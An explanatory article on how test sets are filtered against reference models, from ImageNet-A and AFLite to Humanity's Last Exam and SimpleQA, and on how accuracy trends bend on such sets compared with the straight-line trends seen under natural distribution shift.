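# Test sets filtered against a reference model and the curved accuracy trends they produce

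## Accuracy trends across models and how they are read

To build an adversarially filtered test set, researchers run a chosen machine-learning model (the reference model) over a large pool of labeled examples and keep only those it misclassifies. They usually do this because older tests have become too easy. Guo (2026) notes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that keeping the examples current models still fail is a common remedy once scores on a benchmark approach their ceiling. On ImageNet-A, the best-known image set of this kind, models weaker than the reference model score close to zero, while the scores of somewhat stronger models climb very fast. A plot of many models' scores therefore bends sharply. The bend looks strange only because the same plot is close to a straight line on many other test sets, a pattern researchers established for image classifiers between 2019 and 2021.

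### ImageNet and its replica

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that was the main benchmark for image classification for most of the 2010s. The usual version has 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds, vehicles and household objects. Models train on one part of it, and researchers then score them on 50,000 validation images that were not used in training. For each image, a model assigns a score to every class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. In this field, "accuracy" with no qualifier nearly always means top-1.

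A good score on held-out images is evidence only that the model will do about as well on new images from the same source. In use, the source changes, as when a hospital stains its tissue slides differently or a wildlife camera hangs at a new angle. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested a very mild shift by building a new validation set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet had, and kept to a similar upload period. They then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk grids of 48 candidate images and asked them to pick the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the fraction who picked it became its selection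 frequency. The grids also contained original validation images, so the team could estimate how often workers picked those and sample ten new images per class to match. After a manual check for wrong labels, this produced ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images chosen by people without regard to any classifier's mistakes.

Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, random sampling error is about one point either way, too small to explain the drop. The drop also doesn't seem to come from researchers tuning their models to the old images over the years, since later and better models lost slightly less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues attribute it to small differences in how hard the images are, and a good experiment supports this. When they took the ten images per class that workers had picked most often, average accuracy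 was 2 points above the original. So the selection rule alone, applied to correctly labeled images from one pool, moved scores by about 14 points.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line fit the old and new scores well, both on ImageNetV2 and on the easier variants. Selecting images by human votes could make the test harder or easier without curving the trend.

### One point per model

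The trends appear on a scatter plot in which each point is a model. The horizontal axis shows the model's accuracy on the standard test set, and the vertical axis shows its accuracy on the shifted test set. A model equally accurate on both would lie on the diagonal.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) drew such plots for 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Of these models, 78 were "standard", meaning they were trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special steps to make them robust. On ImageNetV2, every standard model lay below the diagonal, and a straight line fitted them with an r² of 1.00 to two decimals (r² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for). The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet, a set of objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 on a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's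 poorly.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* and looked for it much more widely, using over 3,000 trained models. They found it in satellite images from later years, in photographs from unfamiliar camera traps, and in several remakes of CIFAR-10, a small ten-class image benchmark. On ImageNetV2, their fit over 219 models had an R² of 0.996. In CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it only 1% of the training data moved it along the line. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and other pre-deep-learning methods fell on the same line as neural networks.

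### Logit and probit axes

These plots usually have stretched axes. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100%, and a straight line on ordinary axes ignores both limits. Recht and colleagues' plain linear fit for CIFAR-10 shows the problem:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

For a model that guesses at random among the ten classes, and so scores 10%, the formula gives minus 56%.

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The probit is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both map 50% to zero and send 0% and 100% to minus and plus infinity, so a line on these axes never goes below 0% or above 100% accuracy. They also stretch gains near 100%. On a logit axis, the step from 90% to 99% is about six times as long as the step from 50% to 60%, which suits a field where the last errors are the hardest to remove. Taori and colleagues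 use the logit, and Miller and colleagues use the probit. The two scales are similar, and either one makes the linear trends considerably tighter.

Recht and colleagues also offer a small model of why a line should appear on the probit scale. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). That is the probability that τ plus some standard normal noise stays below s. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then τ plus noise is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The accuracy over the whole set is therefore

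accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit undoes the outer Φ and leaves an expression that is linear in s for both the old and the new test set. The probit accuracy on the new set is therefore a linear function of the probit accuracy on the old set, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Suppose image difficulty has variance 1 in both sets and its mean is half a unit higher in the new one. A model at 80% on the old set then gets about 69% on the new one, and a model at 90% gets about 82%. The better model loses 8 points and the weaker one loses 11, even though they differ only in skill. Recht and colleagues warn against treating this as the true explanation, because it assumes that all classifiers agree on which images are hard and that difficulty is normally distributed in both sets. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

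### Where the line fails

The same 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues lists shifts that lack a clean trend. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumor in a patch of tissue, models that all scored 95% on slides from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the trend had an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that its pixels varied together as image pixels do. There was also no clean trend under one way of splitting the camera-trap data. In the version where the trend held, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the other models.

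Their theoretical model is even more suggestive for filtered test sets. Two classes form clouds of points in d-dimensional space, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centers in a random direction. If that direction is independent of the classifiers, their probit accuracies before and after the shift fall near a line, with deviations of order 1/√d. Intuitively, a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on. If someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction instead, the relation "can be highly non-linear". The analogy is loose because the theorem concerns moving clouds and a filter removes examples, but both the filter and the informed choice of direction use knowledge of a model's behavior to determine the test data.

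The linear trend has held up reasonably well since. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which varies nuisance changes to images continuously, still found that standard and shifted accuracy are correlated. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audited the leading shifted datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them.

A trend over a whole test set may not hold for parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for large subsets on which models with better standard accuracy have *worse* shifted accuracy. In a chest X-ray benchmark, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 shifted images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The search was designed to find negative correlations, so finding one is less surprising than it sounds,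 but the researchers used separate groups of models to choose the subsets and to test them. Their two controls are more relevant to filtering. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, while subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the positive trend as "often" an artifact of aggregation in the preprint, but write "can be" in the NeurIPS version, which is the safer reading.

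### Effective robustness

If standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, a high shifted score is weak evidence of robustness on its own, because it may only mean that the model is good. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model's shifted accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first, so Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

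Comparing the drops is not quite right either, since on a typical trend better models drop less anyway. So they measure each model against the trend:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard set and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted set. β gives the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from a model's standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues get β by fitting a line to the standard models only, on logit axes. ρ is the model's effective robustness in percentage points, which is zero for a model on the line and positive for a model above it.

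The two models have no trend line of their own, but the plain linear fit that Recht and colleagues published for ImageNetV2 (1.11 × accuracy − 20.2) can be used instead. It predicts 68.6% for the model at 80% and 79.7% for the model at 90%, so their effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points and 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points, respectively. These figures are only illustrative, because no model in that fit scored above 83%.

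Real values were much smaller. In Taori and colleagues' data, most techniques meant to make models robust left them on the line for ImageNetV2. The main exception was training on far more data, but even an EfficientNet trained on 300 million extra images dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. A positive ρ can also be misleading, because an intervention may lift a model above the trend while lowering both of its accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention. Models trained against small pixel attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test of consistency across video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions (ResNet-50 is a widely used image network) scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

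All of this depends on the baseline β. The definition allows β to be any curve, and a single straight line is the wrong choice where the trend bends, as it does on ImageNet-A.

### Four things that "adversarial" can mean

The word turns up all over this literature, and it covers test sets that have little in common.

| Kind of test | Where the examples come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | An algorithm makes small changes to an existing image, searching for one that causes an error | Bounded pixel attacks on ImageNet images |
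| Adversarial filtering | Builders gather unmodified examples, then keep those that a reference model gets wrong | ImageNet-A |
| Adversarial collection | People write new examples while trying to make a model fail | Adversarial NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another |
| Natural shift with no model in the selection | Builders gather new examples and people choose among them | ImageNetV2 |

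The last row is there because writers often mention such sets alongside the others, although they are not adversarial. ImageNetV2 is hard for classifiers, but its images were not chosen for being hard.

Success on one kind of test does not carry over to another. In Taori and colleagues' study, among models with a robustness intervention or extra training data, effective robustness to pixel attacks was essentially uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of −0.05). Filtering and collection are easier to confuse with each other. In filtering, the candidate pool exists before the reference model runs, so anyone who still has the pool can check what share survived and what the rest looked like. In collection there may be no such pool, because the writers produce each example in response to the model.

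Even careful authors use the terms for these test sets loosely. Taori and colleagues introduce ImageNet-A under the heading of adversarially filtered shifts, then call it "an adversarially collected dataset" in the next sentence. They also count it as a natural distribution shift, because by "natural" they mean only that nobody altered the images.

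## How test sets are filtered against a reference model

The builders of a filtered test set keep the examples that a reference model gets wrong. They also have to decide where the candidate examples come from, how many chances the model gets at each one, how badly it has to fail, and who checks the examples that remain. Different builders have made these choices quite differently. ImageNet-A is a useful first example because *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao et al., 2019) reports how many images of one class remained after each stage.

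### ImageNet-A

They were worried about spurious cues, which are features that tend to accompany the right answer without being part of it. Cows in photographs usually stand on green pasture, so a classifier can learn to answer "cow" whenever an image contains pasture and still score well on an ordinary test set. Deleting every photograph that a standard classifier gets right removes the ones it gets right because of the background, but also the ones it gets right for good reasons, since the procedure doesn't distinguish between them.

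Hendrycks and colleagues first cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake. Confusing a Persian cat with a candle shows far more about a classifier's faults than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They also left out rare classes (snow leopard), things whose looks have changed since 2012 (iPod), things that mostly appear in the background (valley), and classes that overlap, such as honeycomb, bee, bee house and bee eater.

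For the candidate pool, they downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, a site where users post and identify wildlife, from Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. The labels at this stage were whatever users had typed. The existing ImageNet test set would have been a cleaner source, but it is so small that the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images.

The reference model was ResNet-50, which the team chose because so many people use it. They actually ran two copies. One had learned the full 1,000 classes and then received further training on just the 200. The other had learned the 1,000 classes and stayed as it was, and the team read off only its scores for the 200. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet images of these classes, where normal classifiers usually get 90% or more. The filter then worked as follows:

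1. Both networks classify ten crops of the image, which are ten different cut-outs of the same photograph. If any crop gets the correct class, the image goes.
2. If either network puts more than 15% confidence on the correct class, the image goes, even if another class came out on top.
3. From what is left, the team builds a shortlist in which each confusion appears at most 15 times. A confusion is a true class together with the wrong class that the network chose.
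4. People pick images from the shortlist by hand.

The confidence limit makes the filter much stricter than requiring only a wrong answer. Suppose a network gives 30% to "lynx" and 25% to "Persian cat" for a photograph of a Persian cat. The network is wrong, but the image would not enter ImageNet-A because the correct label came close. Only images that both networks got badly wrong enter the set. The cap of 15 prevents a few common mistakes, such as classifying Persian cats as lynxes, from filling much of it.

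For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two ResNet-50s left 8,925, or 11%. A cap of 15 images per confusion reduced these to 1,452, and people selected 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. ResNet-50's errors on dragonflies were very diverse, since 1,452 images under that cap must cover at least 97 different wrong classes.

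Human choices, as well as ResNet-50's mistakes, determined which images ended up in ImageNet-A. For dragonflies, the classifiers cut the pool by a factor of nine, and people then cut the shortlist by a factor of 18. The images they passed over were not necessarily bad, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more with more time. The 80 images they chose reflect what looked like a clear photograph of a dragonfly to a person who knew the set was supposed to be hard for machines.

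Graduate students selected the images for this set and a companion set over several months. Many photographs show objects from more than one class, which makes the right answer ambiguous, so the students memorized the class list to spot such images. The final set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, an average of about 38 per class.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how far ImageNet-A is from ordinary ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of images by the statistics of the features that a neural network computes from them. ImageNet's own validation and test sets are 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either one. This distance doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because the photographs came from different websites than ImageNet's did, and the team restricted the classes and chose images by hand. An unfiltered sample of the same pool would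 probably be some distance from ImageNet too.

The companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 assigned them to one of those classes with high confidence. It tests whether a model's confidence drops on images of unfamiliar objects.

### Filters that only drop the easy examples

Researchers in language processing were filtering datasets before ImageNet-A existed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that those filters remove only the easiest examples, whereas the ImageNet-A filter also removes examples of medium difficulty and keeps only the hardest.

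The language filters also more specifically targeted annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the answers that let a model pick the right one without reading the question. Many datasets in this field consist of multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers people wrote by hand. People who write hundreds of wrong answers fall into habits, and may make the wrong answers shorter or overuse certain words.

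Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to get around this in *SWAG* by having a language model write the wrong answers. In a SWAG question, the model being tested reads a video caption and the opening words of the next one, then chooses among four endings. The right ending is normally the one from the real caption. For the wrong endings, the language model wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and a filter searched for those hardest to distinguish from real captions by style alone.

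The filtering ran in a loop. Each question started with a few provisional wrong endings. The team randomly assigned 80% of the questions to training and 20% to testing, then trained a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones. On the smaller part, they looked for wrong endings that the classifier rated less likely to be real than the true ending. These were too easy, so they replaced two per question with other candidates that the classifier rated higher. They repeated the process with a new random split each time until the classifier's accuracy stopped falling, having dropped from around 60% to near the chance level.

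The SWAG classifier was deliberately weak. It combined four small models whose inputs were features such as an ending's length, the probability of its wording, the words it contained and the arrangement of its common words. Zellers and colleagues did not want to remove an ending merely because it described an unlikely event, since the task is to judge how likely events are. A SWAG question can therefore still be easy for a model that has learned, for example, that people do not ride horses using a hose.

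Crowd workers then saw each real ending among five machine-written ones, picked the best two of the six and marked any gibberish. They ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time. After workers agreed well on the first thousand of the 113,000 questions in the finished set, each of the rest went to only one worker.

Within months BERT, a much larger language model that Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia, scored over 86% on SWAG, nearly as high as people. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. They reran the filter on SWAG's machine-written endings, this time with BERT as the classifier, and BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. The language model that produced the endings was so weak that nearly all of them had a recognizable style, so the filter had no harder endings to swap in. When they replaced that model with GPT, a stronger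 generator from OpenAI, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30% on four-way questions, where guessing gives 25%.

HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large as the reference model, retraining BERT from its pretrained state on every filtering pass. Its contexts came from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. It used two-sentence endings because BERT got too good at recognizing machine text with three-sentence endings.

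The human check mattered more here than in SWAG. People at first got only 60% of the video-caption questions right, because many of the "wrong" endings that had fooled BERT were sensible. Over several rounds, crowd workers flagged such endings and the team replaced them, until people reached 94%. BERT's score also rose. Some of the endings it found hardest were hard because they were not wrong, and removing them undid part of the filtering. The final set has 70,000 questions.

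### AFLite

Retraining a model like BERT on every pass takes a lot of compute, and SWAG's method works only when a machine can generate surplus wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which needs less compute and removes whole questions instead.

Their questions ask which of two things a word refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, "it" is the trophy, and if "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions in nearly identical pairs, and a separate group of three workers checked each question. About 53,000 passed. AFLite then did the following:

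1. *Represent.* The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and threw those questions away. They used the tuned model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers, its embedding.
2. *Train weak classifiers on random splits.* They drew 10,000 questions at random, trained a simple linear classifier on their embeddings, and let it predict the answers to all the others. They did this 64 times, with a new draw each time.
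3. *Score predictability.* A question's score is the share of these predictions that were right, counting only the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. *Remove the easy examples.* They deleted the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
5. *Repeat* on the remaining questions, with new classifiers and new scores, until a pass finds fewer than 500 questions to delete or only 10,000 questions are left.

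On the first pass, about 50 of the 64 classifiers have not been trained on a given question, and roughly 38 of those must answer it correctly before it becomes a candidate for deletion. The final set had 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the starting number, so the loop ran for about 70 passes.

Because each classifier predicts questions it has never seen, a high score means that the answer follows from a pattern that many other questions share. In one deleted pair, a monkey played with the balls and ignored the blocks because he found them exciting or, in the twin question, dull. The pleasant word goes with the thing he liked, so matching the tone of two words gives the answer, and many other writers had built their questions the same way. No single word reveals this pattern. Sakaguchi and colleagues also tried a filter that looked only at how strongly individual words went with one answer,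 and it barely changed how separable the two answers were in RoBERTa's embeddings. Their measure of separation fell from 2.53 to 2.42 with the word filter and to 0.12 with AFLite, while deleting questions at random left it at 2.51.

AFLite scores questions individually, so it can delete one question in a twin pair and keep the other. About a third of the surviving questions have lost their twin, which was included to stop models from answering by word association.

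In a follow-up, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out what AFLite approximates. Take a dataset S, hold out a random part of it, train a classifier on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. The average of this accuracy over all possible splits is the "representation bias" of S, which we can write as R(S). The ideal filter would search through every subset of at least n examples and return the one with the lowest R. There are far too many subsets for that. But when every held-out part has the same size, R breaks up into a contribution from each example:

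R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ c(i), summed over all examples i in S

Here c(i) is the predictability score from step 3, which is how often a classifier predicts example i correctly when i is held out. Deleting the examples with the highest c(i) is the obvious way to lower R, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, because each deletion changes the classifiers' training data, which changes every other example's score. AFLite therefore deletes a small slice at a time and recomputes the scores.

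Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to several datasets, including SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for which a model must predict whether one sentence follows from the other. Filtering cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. They filtered both the training and test data so that models would train and test on the same kind of example, and the best model still lost about 30 points of accuracy. Models tested on ImageNet-A, by contrast, have normally trained on ordinary ImageNet, so their low scores mix the effect of the filter with the effect of the shift from one kind of image to another.

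The kind of reference model also differs between the two cases. ImageNet-A was filtered with two fixed networks whose accuracy on the standard test set is publicly available. AFLite uses thousands of small classifiers that exist only while the filter is running. Its results depend on RoBERTa, which supplies the embeddings, but the filter doesn't use RoBERTa's own answers to the questions.

### Adversarial NLI

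All of these methods remove examples from a pool. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) instead gave people access to the reference model while they wrote the examples. The task is natural language inference, as in SNLI. Given a passage (the context), a model has to classify a statement (the hypothesis) as definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither.

A crowd worker received a context and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label. The model immediately classified the hypothesis, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each of the three labels. If the model was right, the worker wrote another hypothesis, with up to five tries in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, the worker stopped and explained why they thought it had failed. In one first-round example, the context described a Mexican newspaper editor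 who was assassinated. The worker wrote that another individual had "laid waste" to him, which is true given the passage, but the model classified it as "neither". The worker guessed that the model had not learned the phrase.

The probabilities let a writer see when an example nearly fooled the model and push further in the same direction. They also helped writers, who received a bonus for each confirmed error, earn more. Nie and colleagues compare the writers to friendly hackers looking for weak points in a system.

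Two other people then labeled each example that the model had missed, to verify the error. If both agreed with the writer, the example was kept, and if they didn't, a third person broke the tie. The verifiers could overrule the writer's label, and examples with no agreement were discarded. Over the whole project, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the examples, but verifiers confirmed a model error on only 9.5%. Without the verifiers, about half of the apparent errors in the test sets might have been the writer's mistakes.

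Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each against a stronger model:

| Round | Reference model | Contexts | Training / development / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI (a more varied successor to SNLI) | Wikipedia | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER (claims paired with evidence) and the round 1 data | New Wikipedia passages | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
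| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on all of that plus the round 2 data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts of trials and debates, how-to articles | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 |

The models in rounds 2 and 3 differed only in their random starting points, and the system picked one at random for each submission. This kept writers from learning the quirks of a single network. It also means that one model got each test example from those rounds wrong, but the others may well get it right. Round 1 had only one model, so that model scores exactly zero on the round 1 test set.

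Only the development and test sets consist entirely of verified model errors. The training data, about 96% of the total, also includes hypotheses the model classified correctly. Some writers contributed only to the test sets, so a model cannot score higher on their examples by having learned their habits in training.

### Benchmarks screened against frontier models

From about 2024 on, builders of tests for large language models faced a similar problem to these teams. Leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark that had been hard a few years before. Several groups responded with versions of the Adversarial NLI setup, but the writers were often specialists and the reference models were the best commercial systems of the day. The details of the filtering rule vary widely.

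*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest filter. Its questions came from nearly 1,000 academics and other experts, who tested each question on a panel of models before submitting it. The panel for questions with images was OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o compared each answer with the contributor's. If a question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple choice, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

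Phan and colleagues also describe the multiple-choice rule as requiring the models on average to do worse than random guessing. A question with an image and five options is tested on four models, so if one answers correctly, the average accuracy is 25%, compared with 20% for guessing. The question then passes under the version that allows one correct model but fails under the version based on average accuracy. Contributors probably followed the first version, since it comes with the full list of models.

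The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the model filter and went to human review. In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field gave feedback. In the second, organizers and expert reviewers approved the best questions. The public set has 2,500 questions. Reviewers did not have to check a contributor's solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, which must have been common for graduate-level mathematics.

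After the release, Phan and colleagues screened the questions a second time by comparing models that could search the web with models that couldn't. If only a model with search answered a question correctly, someone checked by hand whether the answer was easy to find online and removed the question if it was.

Even the models on the panel score a little above zero on the finished exam (GPT-4o gets 2.7%), because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Phan and colleagues decided against rerunning the models and deleting the questions that any of them now got right.

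SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, such as who won a certain award in a certain year. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as adversarially collected against GPT-4, but the rule was much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. The paid annotators who wrote the questions marked answers from four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They had to replace a question unless at least one answer was incorrect, so a question that all four models declined to answer was also rejected.

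If each of four models independently has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one is wrong is 76%, while the chance that all four are wrong is below 1%. Real models are not independent, so the actual gap between the two rules is smaller, but a rule that requires only one failure out of four still admits many questions that most of the panel can answer.

For most of the collection period, the four answers came from GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, the team replaced one of them with the older GPT-3.5, making it easier for a question to qualify, so that the benchmark would also distinguish between smaller models. A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first one's answer, and the team kept only questions with matching answers. Wei and colleagues estimated the remaining error rate at about 3%. Haas, Yona and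 colleagues (2025) later made a 1,000-question version, *SimpleQA Verified*, by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and reconciling conflicting sources.

Some builders select whole tasks instead of single questions. BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks that hundreds of researchers contributed. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the makers of BIG-Bench Hard kept 23 tasks on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater. They also required more than 100 examples per task and simple grading. They kept both easy and hard questions within each task.

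By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on this subset too. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one of the same type, using a procedure they call semi-adversarial. They chose two Google models as references because both were capable and fast: Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and an experimental Gemini "Thinking" model that specializes in reasoning. When a draft task was too easy, they made it harder or replaced it, until both models scored below 70%.

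The test designers mostly looked only at the scores, but sometimes they had to read the models' outputs. In one task, the model works out whether a logical expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. The designers first made the expressions much longer, but the reference model still got nearly everything right by solving them with a line of Python code. So they replaced some of the True and False terms with statements that a model has to evaluate first.

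This procedure lets a reference model score up to 70% on a task, so Kazemi and colleagues kept many questions that the reference models can answer. A newer model's score on the benchmark is much less tied to the particular errors of the two Gemini models than a score on ImageNet-A is to those of ResNet-50. The benchmark has 200 questions for each task except one, which has 120.

The practice continued in 2026 with *EuroExec*, which tests models on business decisions of the kind European executives face and grades each answer against a checklist. To pass its "difficulty gate", question writers had to revise the question, the checklist or both until an automatically generated model answer no longer satisfied the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average, compared with 5.7 tries per context in Adversarial NLI. Allowing changes to the checklist is a little worrying, because a writer can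 pass the gate by adding requirements without making the decision any harder. The final questions still varied in difficulty, and the builders used the gate's scores to sort them into easy, medium and hard, with no target number for each.

### The choices side by side

The word "attempts" covers two things that pull in opposite directions. When the model gets more attempts, it becomes harder for an example to survive. Take a question that a model answers correctly half the time. If a single answer decides, the question survives with a probability of 50%. If the model gives ten independent answers and one correct answer is enough for removal, it survives about once in a thousand. (The ten crops in ImageNet-A are all cut from the same photograph, so they are far from independent, and the rule is less severe than this suggests.)

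A question is more likely to survive when its writer gets more attempts. Suppose the writer of that same question rewords it slightly after each correct answer, without making it any harder. The chance that one version gets past the model within five tries is 97%. Some questions in a collected set will have survived this way, and there will be more of them if the writers were more patient. EuroExec questions took 30 tries on average, so there is a serious possibility that some of them survived by chance, although the writers were presumably also improving their questions.

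| Test set | What the selection does | Reference model | Attempts | Source of candidates | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Keeps the hardest images | Two ResNet-50s | Model: ten crops per network, and one correct crop removes the image | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | Graduate students choose from a shortlist |
| SWAG | Swaps out the easiest wrong endings | Four small style models combined, retrained on each pass | Many passes over the pool | 1,023 machine-written endings per question | Mostly one crowd worker per question |
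| HellaSwag | Swaps out the easiest wrong endings | BERT-Large, retrained on each pass | Many passes over the pool | Endings written by GPT | Several rounds with crowd workers |
| WinoGrande (AFLite) | Drops the easiest questions | 64 linear classifiers per pass, on RoBERTa embeddings | Model: about 50 predictions per question on the first pass | Questions by crowd workers | Three workers per question, before the filter |
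| Adversarial NLI | Keeps verified model errors for development and testing | One BERT-Large, then groups of RoBERTa models | Writer: up to 5 tries, later 10 | Statements by crowd workers | Two verifiers, with a third for ties |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Keeps questions that every model misses (one may be right on multiple choice) | Four to six frontier models | Writer: free to revise and try again | Questions by academics and other experts | Two rounds of expert review |
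| SimpleQA | Keeps questions that at least one model gets wrong | Four OpenAI models | Model: one answer from each of the four | Questions by paid annotators | A second annotator answers independently |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Keeps tasks on which both models score below 70% | Two Gemini models | Designer: as many revisions as needed | Harder versions of 23 older tasks | Designers read some model answers to find shortcuts |
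| EuroExec | Keeps questions whose checklist a model answer does not satisfy | An automatic language-model answer | Writer: about 30 on average | Handwritten business decisions | Authors revise the question and checklist themselves |

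## What accuracy looks like on filtered sets, from weak models to strong ones

ImageNet-A offers the best evidence on how accuracy on a filtered test set changes with model strength, because hundreds of image classifiers are public and nearly all of them have an ordinary ImageNet score. Two research groups have plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy for large collections of models, and both plots bend sharply. There is much less evidence for language benchmarks, and most of it is scores that rose over time.

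### The knee on ImageNet-A

Taori and colleagues also tested their 204 models on ImageNet-A to see whether filtering would change the pattern they had found elsewhere. For the horizontal axis, they used each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images from the same 200 classes as ImageNet-A, because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

ResNet-50 gets about 76% on all 1,000 classes, while ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on the 200-class subset. When the filtered and ordinary test sets are scored on the same classes, any gap in accuracy comes from the images, not from the number of possible answers.

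Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the matched classes scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose very fast, and in the high-accuracy range each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call the bend between the flat and steep parts of this trend a knee.

Recht and colleagues' linear fit for ImageNetV2 has a slope of 1.11. ImageNet-A's trend is almost flat below the knee, and above the knee it is at least seven times as steep as the ImageNetV2 fit.

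Taori and colleagues used logit axes here too, and the trend still bends. If a model improves from 93% to 94% on the matched classes and from 5% to 13% on ImageNet-A, it moves 0.16 units along the horizontal axis and 1.04 units up the vertical axis, over six times as far.

The plot shows one line fitted to the models below ResNet-50's accuracy and another fitted to the models above it. The break between the lines was placed at ResNet-50 because that network had filtered the images, and was not estimated from the data. The plot is therefore good evidence that the trend bends somewhere near ResNet-50, but weaker evidence that it bends exactly there.

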